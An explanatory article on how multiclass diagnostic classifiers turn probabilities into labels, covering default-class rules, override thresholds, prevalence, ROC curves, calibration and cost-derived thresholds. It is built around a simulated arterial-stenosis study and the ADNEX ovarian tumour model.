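# Default-class thresholds and reject options in multiclass diagnostic classifiers

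## How a classifier's scores become a diagnosis

A diagnostic classifier is a computer program that labels a patient based on measurements such as blood values or a heart trace. The simplest kind has two labels, "disease" and "no disease". A multiclass diagnostic classifier has several disease labels as well as "no disease". The program computes a score for each label, and a rule turns the scores into one answer. The simplest rule picks the label with the highest score. Some developers instead make "no disease" the default class, which a patient receives unless some disease is probable enough. Others add a reject option, which lets the program give no label and refer the patient to a doctor or a further test. For the same scores, the choice of rule can change whether a patient is sent home or has a biopsy.

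### One patient, four probabilities

In *A proof of concept study for machine learning application to stenosis detection*, Jones, Parr and colleagues (2021) built a small classifier that looks for a stenosis, or narrowed artery, where the abdominal aorta splits into the two common iliac arteries that supply the legs. Its input is up to 66 numbers describing blood pressure and flow at three points. It has four possible answers: no disease, or a narrowing in the aorta, the first iliac or the second iliac. The patients are simulated, so the researchers knew the right answer for every one.

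Suppose a classifier like this one returns the following for an invented patient: no disease 0.45, aorta 0.30, first iliac 0.15, second iliac 0.10. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, set out a standard way to get such numbers. For each label the program multiplies every measurement by a weight learned from earlier patients, adds up the products and adds a constant. The result is a decision score, which can be negative or larger than one and so is not yet a probability. The softmax function converts the scores:

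P(label k) = exp(score k) / (sum of exp(score) over all labels)

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Scores of 1.50, 1.10, 0.41 and 0 produce the four probabilities above.

None of this determines what to do with the patient. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) treats the decision as a separate stage and points out that the possible decisions need not match the possible diseases. For example, a brain scan may show a tumour or no tumour, while the doctor's options are to operate, send the patient home or order more tests.

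The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a range of 5% to 40% for reasonable advanced-surgery cut-offs, based on how clinicians from different countries would set them. A woman with a 20% probability of cancer could therefore be recommended either type of surgery, depending on her clinician's cut-off.

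### The largest-probability rule

The largest-probability rule, which is very common, gives the patient the label with the highest probability, however low that probability is. With four labels, the rule can choose one with a probability just above 0.25. Suppose a classifier gives a patient a probability of 0.45 for "no disease" and a total of 0.55 for three diseases. The patient is more likely ill than well, but the rule chooses "no disease" because the 0.55 is split among the three diseases.

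A classifier with a "no disease" label can make three kinds of error. A miss occurs when it labels a patient who has a disease "no disease". A false alarm occurs when it gives a disease label to a patient without a disease. A wrong-disease error occurs when it gives a patient with one disease the label of another.

Ferrer shows exactly when the largest-probability rule is the best one. Let every error cost 1 and every correct label cost 0. The expected cost of a label is then the total probability of all the other labels, or 1 minus its own probability, and the label with the highest probability has the lowest expected cost. The proof depends on equal costs. If a miss costs 10, a wrong disease 3 and a false alarm 1 (figures chosen only for illustration), the ranking for the same patient changes:

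| Label | Probability | Expected cost, all errors equal | Expected cost, miss 10, wrong disease 3, false alarm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | 0.45 | 0.55 | 5.50 |
| Aorta | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| First iliac | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.65 |
| Second iliac | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.80 |

Even when "no disease" is the most probable class, changing the losses assigned to diagnostic errors can move it from the lowest expected loss to by far the highest. The largest-probability rule would still choose it, because the rule doesn't account for losses.

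Weighting errors unequally has changed results on real diagnoses too. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, dermatologists wrote a table of rewards and penalties that depended on the type of skin cancer. The researchers used the table to train a second model, whose input included the first model's probabilities. On 1,511 test cases, the second model identified 79.5% of melanomas, significantly more than the first, mainly because it relabelled melanomas that the first had classified as moles. The second model also received the first model's internal features, so the gain may not come from the rewards and penalties alone.

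### Counting errors in 1,000 people

How useful a classifier is in a clinic depends on how often it makes each kind of error, which depends heavily on prevalence, the share of the tested population that has the disease. If 1,000 people are tested and 5% have one of the diseases, a classifier that gives some disease label to 90% of the sick and "no disease" to 90% of the healthy will give a disease label to 45 sick people and 95 healthy people.

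| | Receives a disease label | Receives "no disease" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a disease | 45 (40 correct, 5 wrong disease) | 5 missed | 50 |
| Has no disease | 95 false alarms | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who receive a disease label, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without disease who receive "no disease", here 855 of 950, also 90%. The other 95 people without disease receive a disease label, so the false-alarm rate is 10%.

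A patient holding a positive result needs a different figure, the positive predictive value: the share of people with a disease label who really have a disease. It is 45 of 140, or 32%. Roughly two of every three alarms are false, from a test that is right about nine in ten of the sick and nine in ten of the healthy. The healthy outnumber the sick by 19 to 1, so a tenth of the healthy is a bigger group than nine tenths of the sick. In general:

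positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In *KI-gestützte EKG-Diagnostik*, Haverkamp, Hindricks and Strodthoff (2026) discuss an algorithm that predicts atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from a heart trace that looks normal. Its sensitivity is 79% and its specificity 79.5%. In the original study, 8.4% of patients had the condition, so 74% of positive results would be false. Among 50-year-olds in general, about 0.5% have the condition, so the algorithm would flag 208 people in every 1,000, of whom 204 would not have it.

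The arithmetic for a positive predictive value is simple, but people often get it wrong. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, asked 30 physicians and 56 students to estimate positive predictive values in eight medical scenarios. Depending on the scenario, between 65% and 93% of participants got the answer wrong, and the physicians did not do significantly better than the students on a score that also counted confidence.

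Accuracy, the share of all people who receive the correct label, hides the problem. The classifier in the table gets 895 of 1,000 people right. A program that ignored the measurements and told everyone "no disease" would get 950 right and miss every sick patient. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, note that accuracy also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which the largest-probability rule also assumes. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) surveyed papers from 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two large conferences, one on machine learning and one on fairness, with a share above 50% at both.

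With several diseases, it also helps to calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each label, as Jones and colleagues do for their four labels. If the classifier names the wrong disease, the error then counts as both a false negative for the disease the patient has and a false positive for the disease named. The sensitivity for the label "no disease" is the share of healthy people who receive that label, so it equals the specificity in the table above.

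### The ROC curve

A classifier's sensitivity and specificity both change with the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX classified 414 of 434 women with malignant tumours as high-risk, a sensitivity of 95%. It also classified 164 of 460 women with benign tumours as high-risk, a false-alarm rate of 36%. A higher threshold would lower the false-alarm rate but miss more cancers.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. This area is 0.5 for a model that cannot tell the two groups apart and 1 for a perfect one. ADNEX reached 0.91. Each curve requires a single score to threshold, so a multiclass classifier gets one curve per disease, or one curve for a summary score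 such as its largest disease probability.

The curve does not depend on prevalence, so the heart-trace algorithm can have an area under it of 0.87 even though 98% of its alarms among 50-year-olds are false. The curve depends on the order of the probabilities but not their size. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the area unchanged, although a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery.

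### Calibrated probabilities

The ROC curve does not measure calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about one in five patients given a probability of 0.2 has the disease. A classifier can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. ADNEX had an area under the ROC curve of 0.91 in a group of 894 women, but the group had 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted.

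Calibration does not guarantee good ranking either. In a population with 5% prevalence, a program that gives every person a probability of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish people who have the disease from those who don't. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, use this case to argue that an imperfectly calibrated classifier can be far more useful than a calibrated one if its probabilities lead to good decisions. Flores and colleagues narrow the requirement to the decision threshold. If a clinic acts at 10%, patients above that threshold must have the disease more than 10% of the time and patients below it less often. Errors elsewhere on the scale do not change anyone's treatment as long as the clinic keeps that threshold.

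Calibration also depends on the population. Jones and colleagues made half of their virtual patients diseased so that the program had enough examples to learn from, but they put the real rate of arterial disease between 1% and 20%. The invented patient's three disease probabilities add up to 0.55. If that figure is right for a population in which half the people are ill, the patient's odds of disease are 0.55 to 0.45, or 1.22. At a prevalence of 5%, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the patient's odds fall to 0.064 and the probability of disease to about 6%. This correction assumes that measurements among sick people, and among healthy people, are distributed the same way in both populations. At that prevalence, a rule that compared the uncorrected 0.55 with a fixed threshold would use a probability about nine times too high.

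### Building a multiclass classifier from yes-or-no classifiers

Some methods, such as support vector machines, do not produce probabilities that add up to one. A support vector machine separates only two groups, by finding the boundary with the widest margin between them, so developers have to combine several to cover more labels.

One-versus-all trains one classifier per label, each separating that label from all the others. The artery problem needs four classifiers, one for no disease against the rest, one for aorta against the rest, and so on. The patient receives the label whose classifier gives the highest score. As Bandeira and colleagues note, each classifier learns from an imbalanced set of patients. In the artery data, only one virtual patient in six has a narrowed aorta. The four scores come from separately trained classifiers, so they need not add up to one or even share a scale.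 *A pragmatic approach to multi-class classification* (2016) calls comparable responses the most fundamental requirement of any such construction.

One-versus-one trains a classifier for every pair of labels, or K(K − 1)/2 classifiers for K labels and six for the arteries. Each classifier votes for one label of its pair, and the label with the most votes wins. The training sets are smaller and better balanced, but the vote ignores confidence. In an example from *Classic machine learning methods* (2023), a pairwise contest won with probability 0.99 counts the same as one won with 0.51.

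Jones and colleagues tried one-versus-all with logistic regression (a method that outputs probabilities) and one-versus-one with support vector machines. Both approaches were good at recognising which artery had narrowed but very bad at recognising healthy patients, so the researchers made "no disease" the starting assumption.

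## Answering "no disease" unless a disease is probable enough

Jones and colleagues removed the "no disease" classifier from their program to stop it from calling healthy patients ill. The program labels every patient "no disease" by default and replaces that label only if some disease is probable enough. The researchers named this method a custom probabilistic configuration. It is an example of a default-class rule, and the probability a disease must reach is the override threshold, t.

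### From three probabilities to one label

The program has three yes-or-no classifiers, one per artery. Each is a logistic regression, which squeezes a decision score into the range from 0 to 1:

P(this artery is narrowed) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

As in one-versus-all, each classifier learns to separate patients with its own artery narrowed from everyone else. A new patient goes through four steps:

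1. Each classifier computes its probability.
2. The program picks the largest of the three.
3. If that probability is below t, the patient keeps the label "no disease".
4. If it is t or higher, the patient receives the label of the artery it belongs to.

Suppose the classifiers give a patient a probability of 0.62 for narrowing of the aorta, 0.35 for the first iliac and 0.20 for the second. With the threshold t at 0.5 the label is "aorta", and with t at 0.7 it is "no disease". One-versus-all would also compute a probability for "no disease" and choose the label with the highest probability. If that fourth probability were 0.64, the label would be "no disease", and if it were 0.58, the label would be "aorta". The default-class rule doesn't compute a fourth probability, so its label depends only on the disease probabilities and t.

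The rule can miss disease because it uses the largest disease probability rather than the total. Suppose a patient has a calibrated probability of 0.30 for each of three arteries. If no patient has more than one narrowed artery, this patient has a 90% chance of being ill, but with t at 0.5 the label is "no disease". The largest-probability rule has the same problem when the evidence is spread over several diseases.

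### How the researchers made their patients

Jones and colleagues had no large set of real pressure and flow recordings from people known to have healthy or narrowed arteries, so they simulated one. They described each virtual patient with 25 numbers, such as the length, wall thickness and stiffness of the arteries, the resistance of the smaller vessels downstream, and the shape of the pulse of blood entering the aorta. They drew each number at random from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20% of its mean.

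About half of the patients then received one narrowing, which was equally likely to be in the aorta, the first iliac or the second iliac. It blocked 50% to 90% of the artery's cross-section. The researchers computed the resulting pressure and flow using a physical model of pulse waves in elastic tubes, and excluded patients with implausible blood pressures, such as a peak above 225 mmHg.

The multiclass classifiers received six traces, the pressure and the flow where blood enters the aorta and where it leaves each iliac artery. The researchers compressed each trace to 11 numbers, then trained on two thirds of the patients and tested on the rest. The accuracy of the yes-or-no classifiers levelled off beyond about 7,000 patients, so a bigger simulation would probably not have changed much.

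Only one patient in six has any given artery narrowed, so when the researchers trained their single-artery classifiers, they gave each patient with the narrowing five times the weight of a patient without it. This makes the two groups count equally, but it also pushes the classifiers' disease probabilities above the true frequencies.

### What the rule changed

Jones and colleagues compared three multiclass classifiers: one-versus-all with logistic regression, one-versus-one with support vector machines, and the default-class rule with logistic regression. Each cell below gives a label's sensitivity, then its specificity.

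| Label | One-versus-all | One-versus-one | Default-class rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | 5.6% / 98.6% | 12.0% / 91.6% | 49.6% / 83.2% |
| Aorta | 64.2% / 85.1% | 49.3% / 79.8% | 58.1% / 88.2% |
| First iliac | 84.6% / 72.9% | 58.4% / 72.6% | 74.5% / 86.7% |
| Second iliac | 82.5% / 72.5% | 55.0% / 72.5% | 72.2% / 86.0% |

The first row is easy to misread because "no disease" is the label being scored. The false-alarm rate is 100% minus the sensitivity, and the miss rate is 100% minus the specificity, which here is the share of ill patients who get some disease label. Under the default-class rule, 50.4% of healthy people get a false alarm, but a clinician might expect fewer than 20% because the paper sums up the rule as having specificities above 80%.

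The paper doesn't report the wrong-disease rate, but it can be calculated from the table. The three diseases are equally common, so the average of their sensitivities is the share of ill patients for whom the classifier picks the right artery. The wrong-disease rate is what remains after subtracting that share and the share of ill patients classified as "no disease" from 100%.

| | False alarms, % of healthy | Misses, % of ill | Wrong disease, % of ill (derived) | Right disease, % of ill (derived) |
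|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-versus-all | 94.4 | 1.4 | 21.5 | 77.1 |
| One-versus-one | 88.0 | 8.4 | 37.4 | 54.2 |
| Default-class rule | 50.4 | 16.8 | 14.9 | 68.3 |

As a check, the total number of wrong disease labels can also be calculated from the disease specificities. The two totals agree to within about 0.1% of all patients for each classifier.

One-versus-all gave a disease label to 98.6% of ill patients and 94.4% of healthy ones, so its disease labels carried almost no information about whether a patient was ill. The default-class rule is still a weak test, but it separates the two groups better, giving a disease label to 83.2% of ill patients and 50.4% of healthy ones.

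The trouble with one-versus-all probably lay in its "no disease" classifier. Jones and colleagues also trained a logistic regression only to predict whether all three arteries were healthy. It correctly classified 73% of healthy patients and 52% of ill ones, compared with 50% of each for random guessing. Logistic regression can draw only one flat boundary between groups of measurements, and patients with narrowings in different arteries may well lie on different sides of the healthy ones. One-versus-all answers "no disease" only when this weak classifier gives a higher score than the other three.

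Under the default-class rule, a patient counts as healthy if all three disease probabilities are low, so the healthy region has three flat boundaries instead of one. The shares of healthy and ill patients that the rule recognised add up to 133%, compared with 125% for the single logistic regression and 100% for random guessing. A support vector machine with a curved boundary was slightly better at separating healthy from ill patients, with shares of 80% and 57% (137% in total), but it could not identify which artery was narrowed.

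### Is the trade worth it?

The default-class rule cut false alarms from 94.4% to 50.4% of healthy patients and raised misses from 1.4% to 16.8% of ill ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the ratio of healthy to ill people. The table below applies the same error rates to 1,000 people, assuming the three diseases stay equally common. The last row shows the results of a program that answers "no disease" for everyone.

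| | 50% ill: false alarms | Misses | Wrong disease | 5% ill: false alarms | Misses | Wrong disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-versus-all | 472 | 7 | 108 | 897 | 0.7 | 10.8 |
| One-versus-one | 440 | 42 | 187 | 836 | 4.2 | 18.7 |
| Default-class rule | 252 | 84 | 75 | 479 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| Everyone "no disease" | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

In the simulated population, where half the patients are ill, the default-class rule avoids 220 false alarms compared with one-versus-all and adds 77 misses, a little under three to one. With 5% ill, it avoids 418 false alarms and adds 7.7 misses, or about 54 to one. For any prevalence p:

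false alarms avoided per extra miss = 2.86 × (1 − p) / p

Between the 20% and 1% that Jones and colleagues give as the range for arterial disease, the ratio runs from 11 to 283.

Some of the extra misses under the default-class rule are patients whom one-versus-all would have assigned to the wrong artery. At 5% prevalence, they account for a net 3.3 of the 7.7 extra misses. Both methods use the same three disease classifiers, so switching between them can move a patient into or out of "no disease" but not from one artery to another.

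A clinic can also choose not to use the program. At 5% prevalence, the default-class rule finds about 42 of the 50 ill people and raises 479 false alarms, or 11.5 for each person found. Ignoring wrong-disease errors, the rule is therefore the best of these options if the clinic considers one miss worse than about 12 false alarms but not as bad as 54. If a miss matters less than that, not using the program is better, and if it matters more, one-versus-all has the lower total harm. At 50% prevalence, the range is 0.6 to 2.9 false alarms per miss.

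A disease label from this rule would be a reason for a further test, not a diagnosis. At 5% prevalence, the rule flags 520 people in 1,000, and 8% of them are ill. Among the 480 it doesn't flag, 1.8% are ill. Scanning everyone with a disease label would take 520 scans, compared with 946 under one-versus-all. A scan of all three arteries would also correct cases where the rule chose the wrong disease, so those errors would matter less than missed cases, which nobody would follow up.

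### Raising and lowering the threshold

The default-class rule has a threshold, t, that trades false alarms against misses, while one-versus-all has no such setting. Lowering t lets weaker evidence replace the "no disease" default, so misses fall and false alarms rise. Wrong-disease errors also rise, because some of the ill patients who lose the "no disease" label are assigned the wrong artery. Raising t has the opposite effects.

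Jones and colleagues plotted a ROC curve for the "no disease" label and found an area under it of 0.75, so a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one about three times in four.

They did not publish error rates at other thresholds, but a simple model gives an idea of them. Suppose that the largest disease probability, on a suitable scale, follows a bell curve among healthy patients and another of equal width among ill ones. An area of 0.75 then fixes the whole ROC curve, and at a miss rate of 16.8% the curve has a false-alarm rate of 50.3%, almost exactly the 50.4% in the study. Other points on it, for 1,000 people with 5% ill, look like this:

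| Share of ill patients missed | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76% | 2.5 | 717 |
| 10% | 63% | 5 | 597 |
| 16.8% (close to the study's result) | 50% | 8.4 | 479 |
| 30% | 33% | 15 | 317 |
| 50% | 17% | 25 | 162 |

Each further miss avoided adds more false alarms than the last. Lowering the miss rate from 30% to 16.8% adds about 25 false alarms per miss avoided, going on to 10% adds about 35, and going on to 5% adds about 48. By the same model's estimate, a t low enough to match the 1.4% miss rate of one-versus-all would produce false alarms in about 89% of healthy people instead of 94%. Even a clinic that wanted almost no misses would therefore probably do a little better with the default-class rule, though a bell curve is least reliable that far out in the tail.

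The researchers could draw a complete ROC curve only for "no disease". Every patient gets that label at t = 1 and none does at t = 0, so the curve runs from one corner of the plot to the opposite one. The curve for the aorta also starts in a corner, because nobody gets the label "aorta" at t = 1. At t = 0 everybody gets some disease label, but a patient with a narrowed aorta gets the right one only if the aortic probability is the largest of the three disease probabilities, so the curve stops before it reaches the opposite corner.

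The one-versus-all results show roughly where the aortic curve ends. That classifier used the same disease probabilities and left only 1.4% of ill patients with "no disease", so it behaved almost as if t were 0. The curve must end at a sensitivity between 0.64 and 0.68, with a false-positive rate between 0.15 and 0.19. However low t goes, around a third of patients with a narrowed aorta will get the wrong label, because one of their iliac probabilities is higher than the aortic one.

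Jones and colleagues also plotted the "no disease" curve against the published error rates of 193 screening tests, and it performed better than about 20 of them. Many of those tests are for diseases unrelated to arteries, and the researchers acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

### Limits of the study

All of these numbers come from simulated patients, and results in real patients could be better or worse. The simulated pressure and flow signals contain no measurement error. Jones and colleagues expect random noise to do little harm, because compressing each trace to 11 numbers filters most of it out, but they think systematic errors from devices or procedures need proper study. They also drew each patient's characteristics independently, although these are correlated in real people. That probably made the virtual patients more varied than real ones and the narrowings harder to detect.

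No virtual patient has two narrowed arteries. The rule can name only one artery, so it would give an incomplete answer for a patient with two narrowed iliac arteries.

The misses may not be mostly mild cases. The severity of the narrowing made no visible difference to detection by the yes-or-no classifiers that judged the whole network, which missed arteries that were 90% closed about as often as arteries that were half closed. The researchers think natural variation in the blood vessels before and after the simulated arteries masks the effect of severity. They did not repeat this analysis for the default-class rule, but the rule relies on the same measurements.

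The researchers tried the rule only with logistic regression on all six traces. They say support vector machines can't be used this way because they don't output probabilities. The choice of method could matter a lot. On the same traces, the logistic regression for the aorta correctly cleared 62% of patients without a narrowed aorta, while a support vector machine cleared 78% and also found more of the narrowings.

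The most awkward gap is that the paper does not give the value of t behind the results. The appendices to the preprint by Jones and colleagues do not give it either, and they cover only yes-or-no classifiers, but they allow a rough guess. The logistic regressions for single arteries missed 18.0% of narrowings in the aorta, 15.5% in the first iliac and 15.9% in the second, an average of 16.5%. If they used the customary cut-off of 0.5, the multiclass program contained the same classifiers, and t was also 0.5, the default-class rule could miss a patient only when the classifier for the affected artery had missed the narrowing too. Its miss rate could then not exceed 16.5%, and should be lower, since one of the other two classifiers would sometimes report a narrowing. The study found a miss rate of 16.8%, so t was probably somewhat above 0.5.

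### Work since the three-artery study

Jones's doctoral thesis, *Application of machine learning classifiers to arterial disease detection* (2021), devotes a section to the rule and then moves on to a larger, far more realistic network of arteries. Jones, Parr and colleagues report the results for that network in *Machine learning for detection of stenoses and aneurysms* (2021). The network has 71 vessel segments, and the study uses 28,868 healthy virtual patients, each with diseased counterparts. The four diseases are narrowing of the carotid arteries in the neck, narrowing of the subclavian arteries that supply the arms, narrowing of the leg arteries, and a bulge (aneurysm) in the abdominal aorta.

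The researchers did not use the default-class rule there. They trained four separate classifiers, each to tell healthy patients from patients with one of the diseases. Logistic regression, the method behind the rule in the smaller study, now did no better than guessing. Gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, did best:

| Disease | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
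| Carotid narrowing | 93.6% | 93.3% |
| Subclavian narrowing | 85.0% | 86.3% |
| Leg artery narrowing | 91.0% | 92.6% |
| Abdominal aortic aneurysm | 99.6% | 99.8% |

Gradient boosting outputs probabilities, so a default-class rule could in principle use these four classifiers. But a healthy person would then have to pass all four tests. If the tests' errors were independent, 26% of healthy people would fail at least one, nearly twice the false-alarm rate of the worst single test. Depending on how much the errors overlap, the figure could be anywhere from 14% to 28%. Each disease added to a default-class rule gives healthy people another chance to cross the threshold, so t has to increase with the number of diseases to keep the false-alarm rate level. The four classifiers would also need retraining, because each was trained only on healthy patients and patients with its own disease, so we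 don't know how the carotid classifier, for example, would score a patient with an aneurysm.

Legnaro, Guastavino and Marchetti (2025) are also dissatisfied with the largest-probability rule, but they propose a more general alternative in *Multiclass threshold-based classification and model evaluation*. They treat a classifier's softmax output as a point in a simplex, the geometric figure containing every possible list of probabilities that add up to one. With three labels, the simplex is a triangle. A threshold with several components divides the simplex into one region per label, and the largest-probability rule is one special case.

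Under the default-class rule, the three disease probabilities need not add up to one, so they can be plotted as a point in a cube. The answer is "no disease" when the point falls in a smaller cube with sides of length t, in the corner where all three probabilities are zero. Changing t resizes the smaller cube but does not move the boundaries between the regions for different arteries.

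## Deriving the threshold from the costs of a miss and a false alarm

Jones and colleagues did not publish the value of t they used, but a clinic using a default-class rule has to pick one. It can calculate t from how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the general principle of choosing the label with the lowest expected cost. Flores and colleagues credit the physicians Pauker and Kassirer with an early clinical version of this reasoning.

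### One disease

Let p be the calibrated probability that a patient has the disease, Cm the cost of a miss and Cf the cost of a false alarm. Correct labels cost nothing. The label "disease" is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × Cf. The label "no disease" is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × Cm. The clinic should name the disease when:

(1 − p) × Cf ≤ p × Cm

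Cf ≤ p × (Cf + Cm)

p ≥ Cf / (Cf + Cm)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is one third. Conversely, a clinic that acts at a threshold t is treating one miss as equivalent to (1 − t)/t false alarms.

Surgeons often use a 10% threshold for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. Van Calster and colleagues explain that this means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour, so a missed cancer counts nine times as much as needless surgery. Their range of reasonable thresholds runs from 5%, for clinicians who count a missed cancer as 19 needless operations, to 40%, for those who count it as one and a half.

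Costs can be non-monetary, and Elkan's examples include wasted time and the severity of an illness. Cm is the difference between how an ill patient fares with the label "no disease" and with the disease label, allowing for the burden of treatment. Cf is the corresponding difference for a healthy patient. Multiplying every cost by the same positive number or adding the same amount to every cost changes no decision, so only the ratio of Cm to Cf matters.

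The formula needs a calibrated probability, as *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out. For example, ADNEX gave probabilities that were too low for the 894 women in Van Calster and colleagues' study. If a miss counts as nine false alarms, its errors were equivalent to 0.38 false alarms per woman at the 10% threshold, compared with a minimum of 0.35 at a 6% threshold.

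### Several diseases

With several diseases, the clinic must also set a cost, Cw, for naming the wrong one. Let p0 be the probability of "no disease", S = 1 − p0 the total disease probability, and M the largest single disease probability.

The label "no disease" has an expected cost of S × Cm. A disease label can be wrong because the patient is healthy, which has probability p0, or because the patient has another disease. Naming the most probable disease makes the chance of another disease as small as possible, S − M. The clinic should therefore name that disease when:

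p0 × Cf + (S − M) × Cw ≤ S × Cm

Using a single Cw is a simplification, because in principle every pair of true and assigned labels has its own cost. Flores and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of classes. With a "no disease" class included, three diseases need 12 costs and ten diseases need 110. Three simple assumptions about Cw each give a different rule.

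Suppose any disease label starts the same full work-up, which finds the real disease whatever the label was. A wrong disease then costs nothing extra, so Cw = 0:

p0 × Cf ≤ S × Cm

(1 − S) × Cf ≤ S × Cm

S ≥ Cf / (Cf + Cm)

This total-probability rule has the same threshold as the one-disease formula and applies it to the chance that the patient is ill at all.

Now suppose a wrong label leaves the patient as badly off as a miss, so Cw = Cm:

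p0 × Cf + S × Cm − M × Cm ≤ S × Cm

p0 × Cf ≤ M × Cm

M / p0 ≥ Cf / Cm

This ratio rule compares the probability of the most probable disease with that of "no disease". If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, it picks the class with the largest probability. For a softmax classifier, the rule is equivalent to adding log(Cm/Cf) to every disease score and picking the class with the highest score.

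Finally, suppose a wrong label does the harm of both errors: the real disease goes untreated, and the patient has treatment for a disease they don't have. Then Cw = Cm + Cf:

p0 × Cf + (S − M) × (Cm + Cf) ≤ S × Cm

p0 × Cf + S × Cf ≤ M × (Cm + Cf)

Because p0 and S add up to one, the left side is just Cf:

M ≥ Cf / (Cf + Cm)

This is the default-class rule, with t = Cf/(Cf + Cm). With only one disease, M equals S and all three rules are the same.

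A hypothetical patient has a probability of 0.40 for "no disease" and 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 for three diseases. A miss costs 2 and a false alarm costs 1. The label "no disease" has an expected cost of 0.60 × 2 = 1.20 under every rule.

| Rule | Cost of a wrong disease | Expected cost of naming the 0.25 disease | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total-probability | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 is above 0.33 | Disease |
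| Ratio | 2 | 0.40 + 0.35 × 2 = 1.10 | 0.25/0.40 = 0.63 is above 0.50 | Disease |
| Default-class | 3 | 0.40 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.45 | 0.25 is below 0.33 | No disease |

The answer changes when a wrong disease costs more than about 2.29, which is only a little more than a miss.

The patient has a 60% chance of being ill, but the default-class rule still labels them "no disease". If naming the wrong disease really has a cost of 3, that is the right decision, because any disease the clinic named would probably be wrong. But if the clinic could order a general work-up, following the rule would mean sending home a patient who is probably ill.

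The problem gets worse as the number of diseases grows. The default-class rule returns "no disease" when every disease's probability is below the threshold t, so with K diseases the total probability of disease can get close to K times t. With three diseases and t at 10%, a patient could have nearly a 30% chance of illness and still get "no disease". With t at one third, the chance could be close to 100%.

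ADNEX avoids this by using the total risk of malignancy. It estimates probabilities for five tumour types: benign, borderline, stage I invasive, stage II to IV invasive, and a metastasis from another cancer. Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues (2024), in *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer*, explain that the total is the sum of the probabilities of the four types other than benign. A woman with a 3% probability of each of those four has a total of 12%, which is above the usual 10% threshold. A default-class rule with t at 10% would call her tumour benign. The total suits deciding whether to refer her to an oncology centre, because patients with any type of malignant tumour benefit from specialist care. The separate probabilities can then help surgeons plan the operation.

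Many clinics probably fall somewhere between the three assumptions. Suppose a work-up for the wrong disease costs as much as a false alarm but sometimes reveals the real disease. If it does so in a share Cf/Cm of patients, the misses it prevents offset its cost. Naming the wrong disease then costs the same as a miss, so the ratio rule is correct. The required share is one half for the patient above and one in nine at a 10% threshold.

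### A separate threshold for each disease

Some diseases are much worse to miss than others, so we give each disease j its own miss cost, Cmj, and its own probability, pj. We keep the default-class rule's assumption that a wrong label costs as much as the missed disease plus a false alarm.

Compare naming disease j with answering "no disease". If the patient has disease j, naming it saves Cmj. If not, naming it adds Cf, and any other disease the patient has goes unnamed either way. Naming disease j is worthwhile when:

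pj × Cmj ≥ (1 − pj) × Cf

pj ≥ Cf / (Cf + Cmj)

The threshold is therefore lower for a more dangerous disease. If a false alarm has a cost of 1, the threshold is 5% for a disease with a miss cost of 19 and 20% for a disease with a miss cost of 4.

If several diseases pass their thresholds, the clinic should name the one with the highest ratio of probability to threshold, even if another is more probable. Suppose a patient has an 8% probability of the dangerous disease above and a 25% probability of the milder one. The ratios are 1.6 and 1.25, so the clinic should name the dangerous disease. Naming it has an expected cost of 1.92, compared with 2.27 for naming the milder disease and 2.52 for answering "no disease".

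The other two rules change in the same way. The ratio rule compares pj/p0 with Cf/Cmj. The total-probability rule flags the patient when the sum of pj × Cmj over all diseases is at least p0 × Cf, so several small risks of serious diseases can together be enough to flag someone.

Quintana, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models*, give an example from patients with acute diarrhoea at a hospital in Dhaka. For severe dehydration, which requires admission and intravenous fluids, they consider thresholds of 5% to 15%, so a miss counts as much as roughly 6 to 19 needless treatments. For dehydration of any degree they use 60% to 80%, so a needless treatment counts 1.5 to 4 times as much as a miss. They note that overtreatment can be expensive for society where resources are limited. At the midpoints of these ranges, 10% and 70%,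 a patient with a 12% chance of severe dehydration and a 40% chance of any dehydration would be above the threshold for severe dehydration but below the threshold for any dehydration.

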